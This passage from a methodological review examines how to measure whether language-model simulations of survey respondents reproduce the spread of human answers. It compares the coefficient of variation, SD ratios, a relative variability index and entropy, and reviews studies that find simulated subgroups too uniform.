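Models' average ratings can be too high or too low, so there is no standard correction. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model's ratings of generated survey responses were on average 0.23 points lower than the reference ratings. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), three chatbots erred in both directions on one questionnaire, rating the items that people rated low even lower and the items that people rated high even higher. Their answers also varied much less than people's throughout. On the high items, the lower SD and the higher mean would both reduce the CV. On the low items, the lower mean would partly offset the effect of the lower SD, so an analyst who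 used the CV would conclude that the chatbots had flattened some opinions far more than others.

This effect can be large. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county with GPT-4.1 and registered the results before the survey went out. With all 22 new questions on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance averaged 0.06 for the simulated residents and 0.10 for the real ones (SDs of about 0.24 and 0.32). On a question about how often people walk, where higher numbers meant walking less often, the mean was 0.30 for the simulated residents and 0.67 for the real ones.

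If the walking question had those average variances, the simulated CV would be 0.82 and the human CV 0.47. The CV ratio would then be 1.73, which would make the simulation look far too varied. Numbering the answers so that higher means walking more often would change the ratio to 0.37, even though the simulated variance is 40 percent too low either way.

### Means near zero and negative values

The CV divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a mean close to zero can make the CV very large and turn small errors in the mean into large errors in the CV. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to language models and found that some of their scores had CVs above 200 percent. The paper cautions that very low means can inflate the CV on some scales, including one for physical symptoms and one for depression. It also found CVs above 200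 percent on scales with higher means, which it treats as real variability.

The CV misleads even more on scales that run below zero. On an attitude scale from −3 to 3, suppose the human and simulated subgroups both have an SD of 1.5, but their means are 0.1 and 0.5. The CVs are 15 and 3, so judged by their ratio, the simulation appears to have lost 80 percent of the variety when it has lost none. If the human mean were −0.1, its CV would be −15, and a negative amount of spread has no meaning. Some definitions divide by the absolute value of the mean, which removes the minus sign, but the CV still becomes very large when the mean is near zero. The same problem affects bank balances, changes in income and temperatures in degrees Celsius.

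### The largest possible spread at a given mean

The SD also has a weakness on rating scales, because answers can't vary much when a group's average is close to one end. If the mean on a five-point scale is 5, everybody answered 5 and the SD is 0.

At any given mean, the spread is widest when everybody is at one of the two ends. Two people who answer 2 and 4 could move to 1 and 5 without changing the mean, and their answers would be further apart. Mestdagh's supplement to *Sidelining the Mean* (2017) proves that moves like this always increase the variance, and that they can continue until at most one person is left between the ends. For a scale from a to b and a mean of m, the share of people at the top must then be (m − a)/(b − a). In a large group, this gives:

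largest possible SD = √( (m − a)(b − m) )

The relative variability index, as Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) call it in *Sidelining the Mean*, is the actual SD divided by this maximum. It runs from 0, when everybody gives the same answer, to 1, when everybody chooses one end of the scale or the other. In the five-point example, the human mean is 3 and the largest possible SD is √(2 × 2) = 2, so the SD of 1.2 is 60 percent of the maximum. The simulated mean is 4 and the largest possible SD is √(3 × 1) = 1.73, so the same SD is 69 percent. Reversing or renumbering the scale changes neither figure.

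Mestdagh and colleagues developed the index for people who record their moods many times, where a person's average and variability are easy to confuse. For example, the negative emotions of patients with borderline personality disorder vary a great deal, but they show that this may be due entirely to how strong those emotions are on average. They note that the index applies equally to differences between people.

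For simulated subgroups, the index can show whether a low SD goes together with an average that is too extreme. Suppose the real members have a mean of 3.8 and an SD of 1.10, and the simulated ones have a mean of 4.8 and an SD of 0.52. The SD ratio is 0.47, a severe loss, yet each SD is about 60 percent of the largest possible at its mean. This is still homogenisation, because the simulated members' answers vary only about half as much as the real ones. But the matching percentages suggest that the analyst should first find out why the simulated mean is so high.

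The index becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. Mestdagh and colleagues warn that it magnifies errors along with real differences, and they recommend weighting each value by the square of the largest possible SD. A subgroup with a mean of 4.8 would then get about a fifth of the weight of one with a mean of 3. When every simulated respondent picks the top option, the largest possible SD is 0 and the index is undefined, while the SD ratio is 0. The formula above holds only for large groups, so Mestdagh and colleagues provide software that computes the exact maximum for small ones.

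The CV turns out to be a special case of the same idea. If spending has a floor of zero and no ceiling, the spread is widest when one person does all the spending. The largest possible SD is then the mean times the square root of the number of people, so dividing by it gives the CV divided by √n. This is why the CV suits spending and fails on scales with a ceiling. (With 50 real and 500 simulated consumers the √n would distort the comparison, so the plain CV is better there.)

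Test scores have a ceiling as well as a true zero, so the CV causes the same trouble with them as with ratings. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) computed the CV of accuracy across models for each language. The average was 0.956 for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu and 0.706 for the other languages, and the paper concluded that models differ more, in relative terms, where accuracy is low. Part of this difference probably comes from dividing by a lower mean. If models average 20 percent correct in one language and 80 percent in another, with an SD of 10 points in both, the CVs are 0.5 and 0.125. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones swaps the two CVs. Golay, Fagot and Lecerf (2013), in *Against coefficient of variation for estimation of intraindividual variability with accuracy measures*, rejected the CV for accuracy scores and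 instead divided the SD by its maximum possible value.

### Yes/no questions

On a question with two answers, the SD equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. Every answer is at one end of the scale or the other, so the relative variability index is always 1.

An SD ratio for such a yes-or-no question is redundant at best and can mislead. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* uses an example in which 40 percent of the real population and 60 percent of the simulated one give the positive answer. Both SDs are 0.49, so the SD ratio is 1 even though the model has put the majority on the wrong side. If 60 percent of real members and 90 percent of simulated ones say yes, the SD ratio is 0.61. This reflects a real loss of disagreement, but the two percentages already show it and are easier to understand.

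Adding up several yes/no questions gives a score that can carry more information than a single question. Suppose a survey counts how many of ten welfare programmes each person supports. If all members of a subgroup were equally likely to support each programme, and decided on each independently, the count would have a relative variability index of 1/√10, or about 0.32. Real people who support one programme often support the others too, so their index should be higher. A simulated subgroup could match the human percentages on all ten questions and still have too low an index on the count, because its members lack that consistency.

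### Answers without an order

When the answers have no order, as with a favourite brand or main news source, the mean and SD depend on the arbitrary numbering of the options. Two other measures use only the share of people who chose each answer.

The variation ratio is 1 minus the share of the most common answer. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how the remaining people are spread over the other answers. (In spite of its name, it does not compare two groups.)

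Entropy uses all the shares. With pₖ for the share of people who choose answer k, it is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

An unused answer contributes nothing. Raising e to the power of H turns entropy into the effective number of answers: a group with a value of 3 is as varied as one that divides evenly among three answers. Below are invented figures for the main source of news in one subgroup and in two simulations of it:

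| Main source of news | Human | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Social media | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Newspapers | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Radio | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Variation ratio | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The two simulations have the same variation ratio, but simulation A has lost newspapers and radio, so its effective number is lower. Small samples make entropy look lower than it is, because rare answers may not turn up. With 50 people and four possible answers, the effective number is only about 3 percent too low.

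Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, used the effective number to compare six language models with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier study. The participants had rated how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions, such as pride or guilt, in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the models an American, a Mexican or a Chilean persona and took 190 draws for every combination of emotion and situation. The averages were:

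| | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.94 | 2.79 |
| Mexico | 5.26 | 3.30 |
| Chile | 5.26 | 3.23 |

Human answers covered nearly the whole six-point scale, while the models effectively used about three points. However, two models matched or exceeded human diversity in how strongly Latin Americans would express friendly feelings. The personas contained only a cultural label, so all of the models' variety came from differences between runs. Richer personas might have produced more variety.

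Bhattacharyya and colleagues also raised the temperature as high as possible without making each model incoherent. Diversity did not change significantly in most models. It rose most in Qwen 3, but that model's answers then matched the human patterns less well.

Entropy ignores the order of the answers, which is a drawback on a rating scale like this one. A group that splits evenly between 3 and 4 and a group that splits evenly between 1 and 6 both have an effective number of 2, but their SDs are 0.5 and 2.5. For ratings, entropy is useful alongside the SD but cannot replace it.

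### How often researchers report the CV

Studies that compare simulated and human subgroups almost always report SDs, variances or their ratios. They seem almost never to report the CV of a subgroup's answers alongside a human benchmark. This is sensible because most of these studies use rating scales.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared six models with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories on life satisfaction, rated from 1 to 10. Within income groups, the SD averaged 2.168 for the people and between 0.864 and 1.642 for the models.

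Powdthavee also wanted to know whether the models show the most disagreement in the same income groups as people do. This needs a relative measure, so Powdthavee divided each group's SD by the average SD of all groups from the same source, instead of by the group's mean. If two human groups have SDs of 3 and 2 and a model gives 1.5 and 1, the results are 1.2 and 0.8 for both sources, and the model's overall loss of half the spread does not affect the comparison. Dividing by the mean would have mixed two effects, because richer people are both more satisfied on average and more alike, and each of these lowers the CV.

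When CVs do appear in research on language models, they usually measure something other than variety within a group. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) ran personality tests 100 times on each model and used the CV to check how consistent the scores were, which is closer to measuring run-to-run variation.

The CV in SynthBench's *Methodology*, which describes a benchmark for simulated survey respondents, is easier to misread. For each demographic group, SynthBench scores how closely the simulated answers match the real ones. It then subtracts the CV of those scores across groups from 1 to get "subgroup consistency". Three groups with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a CV of 0.10 and a consistency of 0.90, while three groups that all score 0.5 have a CV of 0 and a perfect consistency of 1. Subgroup consistency measures how even a model's accuracy is across groups,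 so a model that flattened every group equally badly would score very high.

The suitable measure of spread depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Example | Suitable measure | Use the CV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a true zero and no ceiling | Monthly spending, number of visits | SD ratio for spread in units, CV ratio for relative spread | Yes, if the mean is well above zero and the SD grows in proportion to it |
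| Amount that can be negative | Bank balance, change in income | SD ratio | No |
| Rating scale | Agreement from 1 to 5, attitude from −3 to 3 | SD ratio, with the relative variability index as a check on the effect of the mean | No |
| Score with a ceiling | Percentage of correct answers, number of programmes supported out of ten | SD ratio and relative variability index | No |
| Yes or no | Intends to vote | The share who say yes | No |
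| Categories without an order | Main source of news | The share for each answer, with the effective number of answers or the variation ratio as a summary | No |

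## The case that simulated subgroups lose much of their real variety

Researchers who compare simulated respondents with real ones often conclude that language models make members of a social group far too alike. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue that models present social groups as uniform and ignore or erase their minority views. (Das Man is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous crowd whose opinions people adopt without thinking.) Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, call the problem insufficient individuation. On their account, a model has a default answer to each question, and describing a person to the model changes that answer too little.

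People who hold this view still see a use for simulated respondents. Tsai and Lai would use them to compare averages, after checking them against human data, but would use a human panel for any decision that depends on how consumers differ. The disputed claim is that the loss of variety is large on most questions and that describing each person in more detail does not repair it.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

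James Bisbee and four colleagues published a test in 2024 that much of the later work cites. They used the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that asks American voters to rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They built a persona for each of 7,530 people who took part in 2016 or 2020, using the person's age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, then answered as each persona 30 times. Each reply rated 16 groups, including Muslims, immigrants and the Republican Party, for a total of 3,614,400 ratings.

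For the sample as a whole, every simulated average fell within one human SD of the real one, though this is a lenient standard because one SD was about 20 points. The simulated averages also put the groups in roughly the right order from coldest to warmest. But even in the whole sample, the spread of simulated answers was too narrow on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups.

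The problems grew when Bisbee and colleagues sorted the respondents by party and race. Within these subgroups, the simulated SDs were far smaller than the real ones, and the averages were often off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did. The loss of variety was clearest in how much warmer partisans felt towards their own party than towards the other. The SD of that gap was 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones, a ratio of 0.51.

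Averaging the thirty draws per persona probably did not cause the narrow spread. Bisbee and colleagues averaged the draws for most of their analyses, but they used only the first draw when they calculated uncertainty. They also remark that the simulated spread is too narrow even though it includes chance variation from the model's sampling, which would make little sense if they were describing averaged answers.

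The researchers expected this to be an easy test for the model, because the survey is famous, the topic is American politics and the model's training data reached past both elections. Even so, the links between persona attributes and feelings were unreliable. When the researchers predicted the ratings from the attributes, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. The study is strong evidence about one model in 2023, but its numbers do not apply to later models.

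### "Machine bias" and nearly unanimous subgroups

In 2025 Julien Boelaert and colleagues studied why models fail to simulate populations, and called the pattern of errors "machine bias". As Li and colleagues describe the work, it found that the errors were unpredictable and that simulated subpopulations varied much less from one another than real ones do. This contradicts the common suspicion that models answer like members of social groups over-represented in the training data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises this kind of result, for questions from the World Values Survey, as low variance with a bias that changes from topic to topic.

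Boelaert and colleagues' result concerns group averages rather than disagreement among group members, so it fits the view but is not direct evidence of homogenisation.

Li and colleagues measured uniformity inside subgroups. They sorted 6,475 respondents to the 2020 ANES by sex, race, education and religion, which gave 395 subgroups, and wrote one persona for each. The models were GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One question offered five positions on abortion law, and the other offered four policies towards unauthorised immigrants. Li and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave each option, which amounts to sampling an unlimited number of answers.

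Their measure was the variation ratio. They counted the subgroups in which it was below 5 percent, meaning that one answer had more than 95 percent:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 8B | 30% | lower than the other models |

In the human data, 40 percent of these subgroups appear almost unanimous on abortion, even though Americans argue about it constantly. This is because the subgroups are small. With 6,475 people in 395 subgroups, the average subgroup has 16 members, and many have far fewer. For example, the sample has only 46 Muslims to divide among 60 possible combinations of sex, race and education.

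A subgroup with one member is always unanimous. Two people picked at random from the whole sample would give the same answer about abortion 33 percent of the time, and three people would all agree 14 percent of the time. A subgroup counts as uniform if more than 95 percent of its members give the same answer, so a subgroup of 20 or fewer counts only if everyone in it happens to agree.

The most common answer on abortion has an average share of 77 percent when every subgroup counts equally, but only 56 percent when subgroups are weighted by population. The typical American therefore belongs to a subgroup in which only a little over half of the members share the leading view.

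This flaw makes the evidence for the view look weaker. The models' figures come from probabilities, so they do not depend on how many people are in a subgroup. Without the tiny subgroups, the human figure would fall well below 40 percent, and the contrast with GPT-4 would be sharper. The two smaller Llama models might also stop looking like exceptions on abortion, since the human figure they match is too high. Li and colleagues note that the 5 percent threshold is arbitrary, and that the smaller models look more uniform than people across the full range of variation ratios.

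A different weakness does favour the view. Each persona contained four facts, and a real subgroup defined by those facts includes young and old people, Democrats and Republicans. The model received one description for all of them, so any variety in its answers had to come from chance. The answers from GPT-4 and the largest Llama also depended heavily on which facts the persona contained. When the persona gave sex alone, or sex with race and education added, their most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the persona also named a religion, the most common answer across all personas became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Half of the real respondents chose the first answer and less than a quarter chose the second.

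### Digital twins of 1,784 people

Studies with much richer personas can help show whether sparse personas are the whole problem. Peng and colleagues built digital twins, each based on one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The answers for one twin ran to about 128,000 characters. The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answer the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes.

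The twins' SD was lower than the human SD on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on 140 of these, using a strict threshold that adjusts for the 164 tests. This is the broadest evidence for the view, since it covers many kinds of questions and pairs each simulated answer with one from the person being simulated.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* measures how much spread the twins lost on 133 of the questions. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, the median ratio of the twins' SD to the human SD was 0.63, so on a typical question the twins had lost more than a third of the human spread. The same paper found a median of 0.58 on the survey from which the twins came. On a collection of social science experiments, the median was 0.49, even though researchers had already fine-tuned that model (trained it further) on human answers from 170 other experiments.

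Noise in the human answers explains a good part of this gap, but not all of it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* analysed repeated answers given about four weeks apart and found that lasting differences accounted for 61.2 percent of the variance among people answering the same question. The SD of those lasting differences was therefore √0.612 ≈ 0.78 of the observed SD. Even if we generously assume that none of the variation among the twins was chance, they had only 0.58 / 0.78 ≈ 0.74 of the lasting human spread.

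Peng and colleagues also asked how far the personal information had moved the model. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between different sets:

| Distance between the full twins and | Average |
|---|---|
| The same model given only 14 demographic facts | 0.132 |
| The same model given no personal information | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

They read this as a sign that the twins' answers stay too close to the model's defaults and rely heavily on demographics. The comparison is somewhat biased against the twins. Real answers are more spread out and contain noise, so almost any prediction will be further from them than from another set of narrow predictions. The result therefore partly reflects the same missing spread.

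Giving the model each person's full record, rather than demographics alone, raised the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers from 0.145 to 0.197. The extra detail helped the model tell which people would give higher answers than others, but the twins' answers varied too little from person to person.

In the Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues also used rich personas, giving the model each resident's answers to 258 earlier questions. The model could not have memorized the results, which did not exist yet. Despite the detailed personas, the simulated variance was only about 60 percent of the human variance. The model also predicted poorly which questions would divide people. Its ranking of the 22 questions by variance had a correlation of 0.31 with the real ranking, while the rankings from two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.92. A researcher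 could not repair such answers by widening the spread on every question by the same factor, because that would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Consumers, ideal families and digital skills

The 2026 studies extend the finding to other subjects, some more strongly than others. In Tsai and Lai's visual-marketing experiments, when the prompt contained no results from the original experiments, the average SD ratio was between 0.34 and 0.50 for both models and both input formats tested. When the prompt included such results, the lowest average was about 0.28, and none of the twelve combinations reached 1.

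These are the lowest ratios in this group of studies, and the design may explain some of the loss. Each persona consisted of an age, a gender and a location, and these facts made almost no difference to the ratings, so chance was the main source of variety. Tsai and Lai reran one experiment at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and the spread stayed narrow. Both models were small and inexpensive.

*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) used a survey in which people read short descriptions of invented families and rated how close each came to the ideal. The families differed in income, communication and standing in the community. The human ratings came from 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. The researchers gave the same descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, with personas based on the real respondents, and tested DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.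 The variance of the ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1 for the models and between 2.4 and 2.6 for the humans.

*AI as Respondent* calls this sharp compression, which is fair for the lowest figure but too strong for the highest. The SD ratio is √(1.1/2.6) = 0.65 for the most distant pair of values and √(2.1/2.4) = 0.94 for the closest pair. Ratings in a vignette survey vary both because people disagree about the same family and because the families differ. The models placed too much weight on good communication and respect, which pushes their ratings of different families further apart. If the reported variances cover all ratings together, disagreement about any one family may have shrunk more than those variances indicate.

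Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, come closest to measuring homogenisation directly. Their human benchmark was a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated whether they could do 14 tasks without help, seven on a computer and seven on a mobile device, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). Total scores for each kind of device could therefore range from 7 to 28. They chose 1,300 ready-made personas that matched the population in age, education, region and sex, and had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, answer as each persona, one question at a time, at temperature 1.

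They then split the variance of the total scores into the part between groups of the same age and education and the part inside those groups:

| Simulated variance / human variance | Computer | Mobile device |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| Within groups | 0.394 | 0.448 |
| SD ratio within groups | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Simulated people of the same age and education differed too little from one another, and so did the groups as a whole.

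Most of the missing variety was at the bottom of the scale. Real respondents chose "not at all" in 21.5 percent of their answers about computers, while simulated respondents chose it in 0.18 percent. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3 percent said "not at all" to all seven computer tasks, but no simulated respondent did. The real people in that subgroup were nearly unanimous, and the simulation's main error there was an average score of 14.6 instead of 7.5. But leaving such people out of the simulation still reduces the variety of the whole sample.

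The personas contained little information about digital skills. Of the 59 personas in that oldest and least educated subgroup, one included low ability. In a preregistered test, Song and Hong therefore added facts from matched real people, such as which devices they had at home and whether they had used the internet in the past month. The share of "not at all" answers for computer tasks rose to 1.25 percent, still a small fraction of the human rate.

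Even when 25 personas stated directly that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model answered "not at all" to only 17 percent of their computer questions and "not really" to 75 percent. Real people in the same situation answered "not at all" 78 percent of the time. The model had the relevant information but still usually avoided the end of the scale. With only 25 personas and no matching on other characteristics, this result hints at the mechanism but does not measure it.

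### Spread in the whole sample and spread inside subgroups

Several of these studies measured spread across everybody at once. They still say something about subgroups, because of the law of total variance. Simulated within-group variance cannot be larger than simulated total variance. Let T be the simulated total variance divided by the human total, and let w be the share of human variance that lies within subgroups. Then:

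simulated within-group variance / human within-group variance ≤ T / w

The digital twins' median SD ratio of 0.63 makes T about 0.40. *Item-Mean Surrogates* cites evidence that persona variables explain less than 10 percent of the variance in human answers on many tasks, so w is often at least 0.9. When it is, the within-group variance ratio is at most 0.40 / 0.9 = 0.44, and the SD ratio is at most 0.66. These limits apply to the average over subgroups, so an individual subgroup could still keep its full spread. The same calculation rules out almost nothing for the best case in the vignette study, where T is 0.875 and the limit on the SD ratio is 0.99.

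The inference works in one direction only, because exaggerated gaps between groups can hide a loss inside them. The table includes two studies from earlier sections that measured spread inside groups:

| Study | Spread measured among | Simulated spread compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | Partisans, and subgroups by party and race | SD ratio 0.51 for the gap between the parties |
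| Li and colleagues | People of the same sex, race, education and religion | 80% of subgroups nearly unanimous on abortion with GPT-4, against 40% |
| Song and Hong | People of the same age and education | SD ratios 0.63 and 0.67 |
| Powdthavee | People in the same income group | SD ratios 0.40 to 0.76 |
| Suchecki and Florès | People with similar profiles | SD ratio about 0.56 for Gemini |
| Peng and colleagues | Whole sample | SD lower on 154 of 164 outcomes |
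| Bafna and colleagues | Whole sample | SD ratio about 0.77 |
| Peng, Aassve and Cavalli | Whole sample | SD ratio between 0.65 and 0.94 |
| Tsai and Lai | People who saw the same image | SD ratios 0.34 to 0.50 without added results |

The last row groups people by the image they were randomly assigned to see, so each group is a random slice of the whole sample rather than a social subgroup.

Studies that measured spread within social groups mostly found SD ratios between about 0.4 and 0.75, meaning that the simulated groups lost about 25% to 60% of the human spread. The agreement between these studies makes the loss more credible, because they used different models, countries and questions, and most gave the model real people's attributes. The exact ratios are less certain because few studies reported an interval for the ratio within each subgroup.

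### Larger and newer models

Better models may not restore the variety, since the little evidence on size suggests that larger models lose more of it. On the abortion question, the share of nearly unanimous subgroups rose from 30 percent for the smallest Llama to 40 percent for the middle one and 80 percent for the largest. That is only one question and one family of models, so the pattern may not hold more generally.

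There is also little evidence comparing older and newer models. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had an average SD ratio of 0.34 in Tsai and Lai's experiments, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o-mini. Peng and colleagues rebuilt their twins with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1 on accuracy or correlation. The newer twins could still be more varied, since neither measure tests for that directly. Song and Hong cite an audit of 37 models by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), which found low-variance answers on three questionnaires. Telling the models to avoid bias or showing them example answers did not eliminate the low variance.

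None of these studies reports a subgroup's spread for a leading model of late 2026. Even the Baltimore study, published in November of that year, used a model from April 2025. Studies use older models because survey simulation research takes months and is easier to repeat with a fixed model. So anyone who says today's best models flatten subgroups by a third is extrapolating from weaker ones.

### Exceptions, and what would count against the view

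The most striking exception is GPT-3, an old model. *Item-Mean Surrogates* analysed GPT-3's simulated answers to the 2016 ANES, taken from the study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon samples, and found a median SD ratio of 0.99. This shows that language models don't always narrow the overall spread of answers. However, the result covers only four questions and the whole sample, so it doesn't establish that the spread inside subgroups was right.

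The less favourable studies also contain exceptions. The digital twins' SD was no lower than the human SD on ten of the 164 outcomes. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' comparison of emotions, two of six models gave answers at least as varied as Latin Americans' about how strongly they would express friendly feelings. On the mobile-device scale, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of a sample) of Song and Hong's simulated respondents was 97 percent of the human one, with an interval from 83 to 111 percent. Their SD ratio was only 0.73, because the people at the extremes were missing. An analyst interested in typical users would have found little wrong with this sample, even though it included nobody who could not use a phone.

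These cases are enough to reject the strong claim that models always flatten groups. Most of the tests so far are consistent with the more modest claim that ordinary persona prompts usually do. Refuting that claim would take SD ratios close to 1 inside ordinary social subgroups, on most of a varied set of questions, with one draw per persona. The subgroups would also have to be large enough to estimate the ratio precisely. With 200 real members, 500 simulated ones and roughly bell-shaped answers, the 95 percent interval around a ratio of 1 would run from about 0.89 to 1.12. With only 16 real members, the size of Li and colleagues' average subgroup, it would run from about 0.70 to 1.44, so the comparison could miss a loss of a quarter of the spread.

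Evidence that bogus respondents produced much of the spread in the human answers would also weaken this view. This is a real concern for the digital-twin study, which recruited people through an online panel. It is less of a concern for the ANES and the Korean survey, which use probability sampling, and simulated answers to those surveys also show large losses of variety.

The loss of variety may come partly from how the models are asked. Nearly all of these studies made the model play one person and give one answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) instead asked models to estimate the distribution of a whole group's answers, and the results came much closer to the human distributions than single answers did. Its measure combines errors in the average with errors in the spread, so it does not isolate lost variety. Still, models may contain more information about a group's disagreement than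 their single answers show.

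## The case that better ways of asking can restore the spread

Suppose 55 percent of a 500-person subgroup would answer 4 on a five-point question, and the rest would spread over the other options. Someone who knew these shares exactly and had to guess each member's answer should guess 4 every time. Each guess is the best available, but together the guesses have an SD of 0. Optimists about silicon samples think something similar happens with language models. They think the model contains information about a group's range of opinion, and that researchers lose it by asking for one number from one persona at a time.

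If that is right, the low SD ratios of ordinary silicon samples come from asking the question badly, and asking it better should raise them. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. Other researchers keep the question and change what the persona contains, how randomly the model answers, or the model itself.

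### Algorithmic fidelity

The optimistic view goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, which a political science journal published in 2023. People usually spoke of "algorithmic bias" as a single slant that a model has on every topic. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contains many biases, each resembling the outlook of a different part of American society, and that a description of a person selects the matching one. Their term "algorithmic fidelity" means the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. They set four criteria for it:

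- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People who read the answers can infer key facts about the persona.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They wrote a short first-person backstory for each real respondent to several American surveys ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and let GPT-3 continue the text. Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, but backstories from a representative survey correct the mix. With V for a vote and B for a backstory:

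P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

The survey provides P(B), the share of people with each backstory, and the model has to provide P(V | B), the way votes divide among people who share a backstory. Homogenisation is an error in P(V | B), so correcting P(B) cannot remove it.

In one of their three studies, GPT-3 and humans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged 7,675 of these lists without knowing who had written them. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. The other two studies compared the relationships among demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour.

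None of the four criteria requires a subgroup's simulated members to disagree as much as its real members do, and Argyle and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds. A model could get the direction of every relationship right and still make each group too uniform. Other researchers later found near-human spread in GPT-3's answers, but they measured it across the whole sample, not within subgroups. So the founding study supports the idea that a model contains different outlooks, but it doesn't show that the variety within each one is right.

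### Asking for words and converting them to ratings

Maier and colleagues call their method semantic similarity rating. The simulated consumer never sees a rating scale. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a demographic persona and a description of a product. It answers the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?" briefly, in words.
2. The researcher writes five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, running from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
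3. A separate program converts the answer and the five statements into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
4. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between the answer and each statement. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.
5. The researcher subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by their sum. The five results add up to 1 and serve as the probabilities of the five ratings.

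With γᵣ for the similarity to statement r, the last step is:

p(r) = (γᵣ − γₘᵢₙ) / Σ(γₛ − γₘᵢₙ)

Here is an invented example, for an answer like "I'd probably buy it":

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| After subtracting 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Probability | 0% | 8% | 21% | 38% | 33% |

Without the subtraction, every rating would have a probability between 16 and 23 percent, because even opposite statements about buying a product have fairly similar embeddings. The subtraction always leaves one rating with a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues used six sets of reference statements and averaged the results, which reduces this effect.

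The single answer in the example has an SD of 0.93. If 300 simulated consumers all wrote that answer, the panel's SD would also be 0.93. Semantic similarity rating can therefore greatly raise the SD without making the consumers differ more from one another. Maier and colleagues defend the mapping by arguing that words are ambiguous, and that "I'd probably buy it" could reasonably mean a 4 or a 5.

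They tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 American respondents in all, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate consumers. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative shares (the share answering 1, the share answering 1 or 2, and so on). Correlation attainment measures how well the simulation ranks the products, as a percentage of the best correlation that the noisy human data allow.

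| Way of asking | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, Gemini | Attainment, GPT-4o | Attainment, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 82% | 80% |
| Words, which the same model then rates | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% | 92% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% | 91% |

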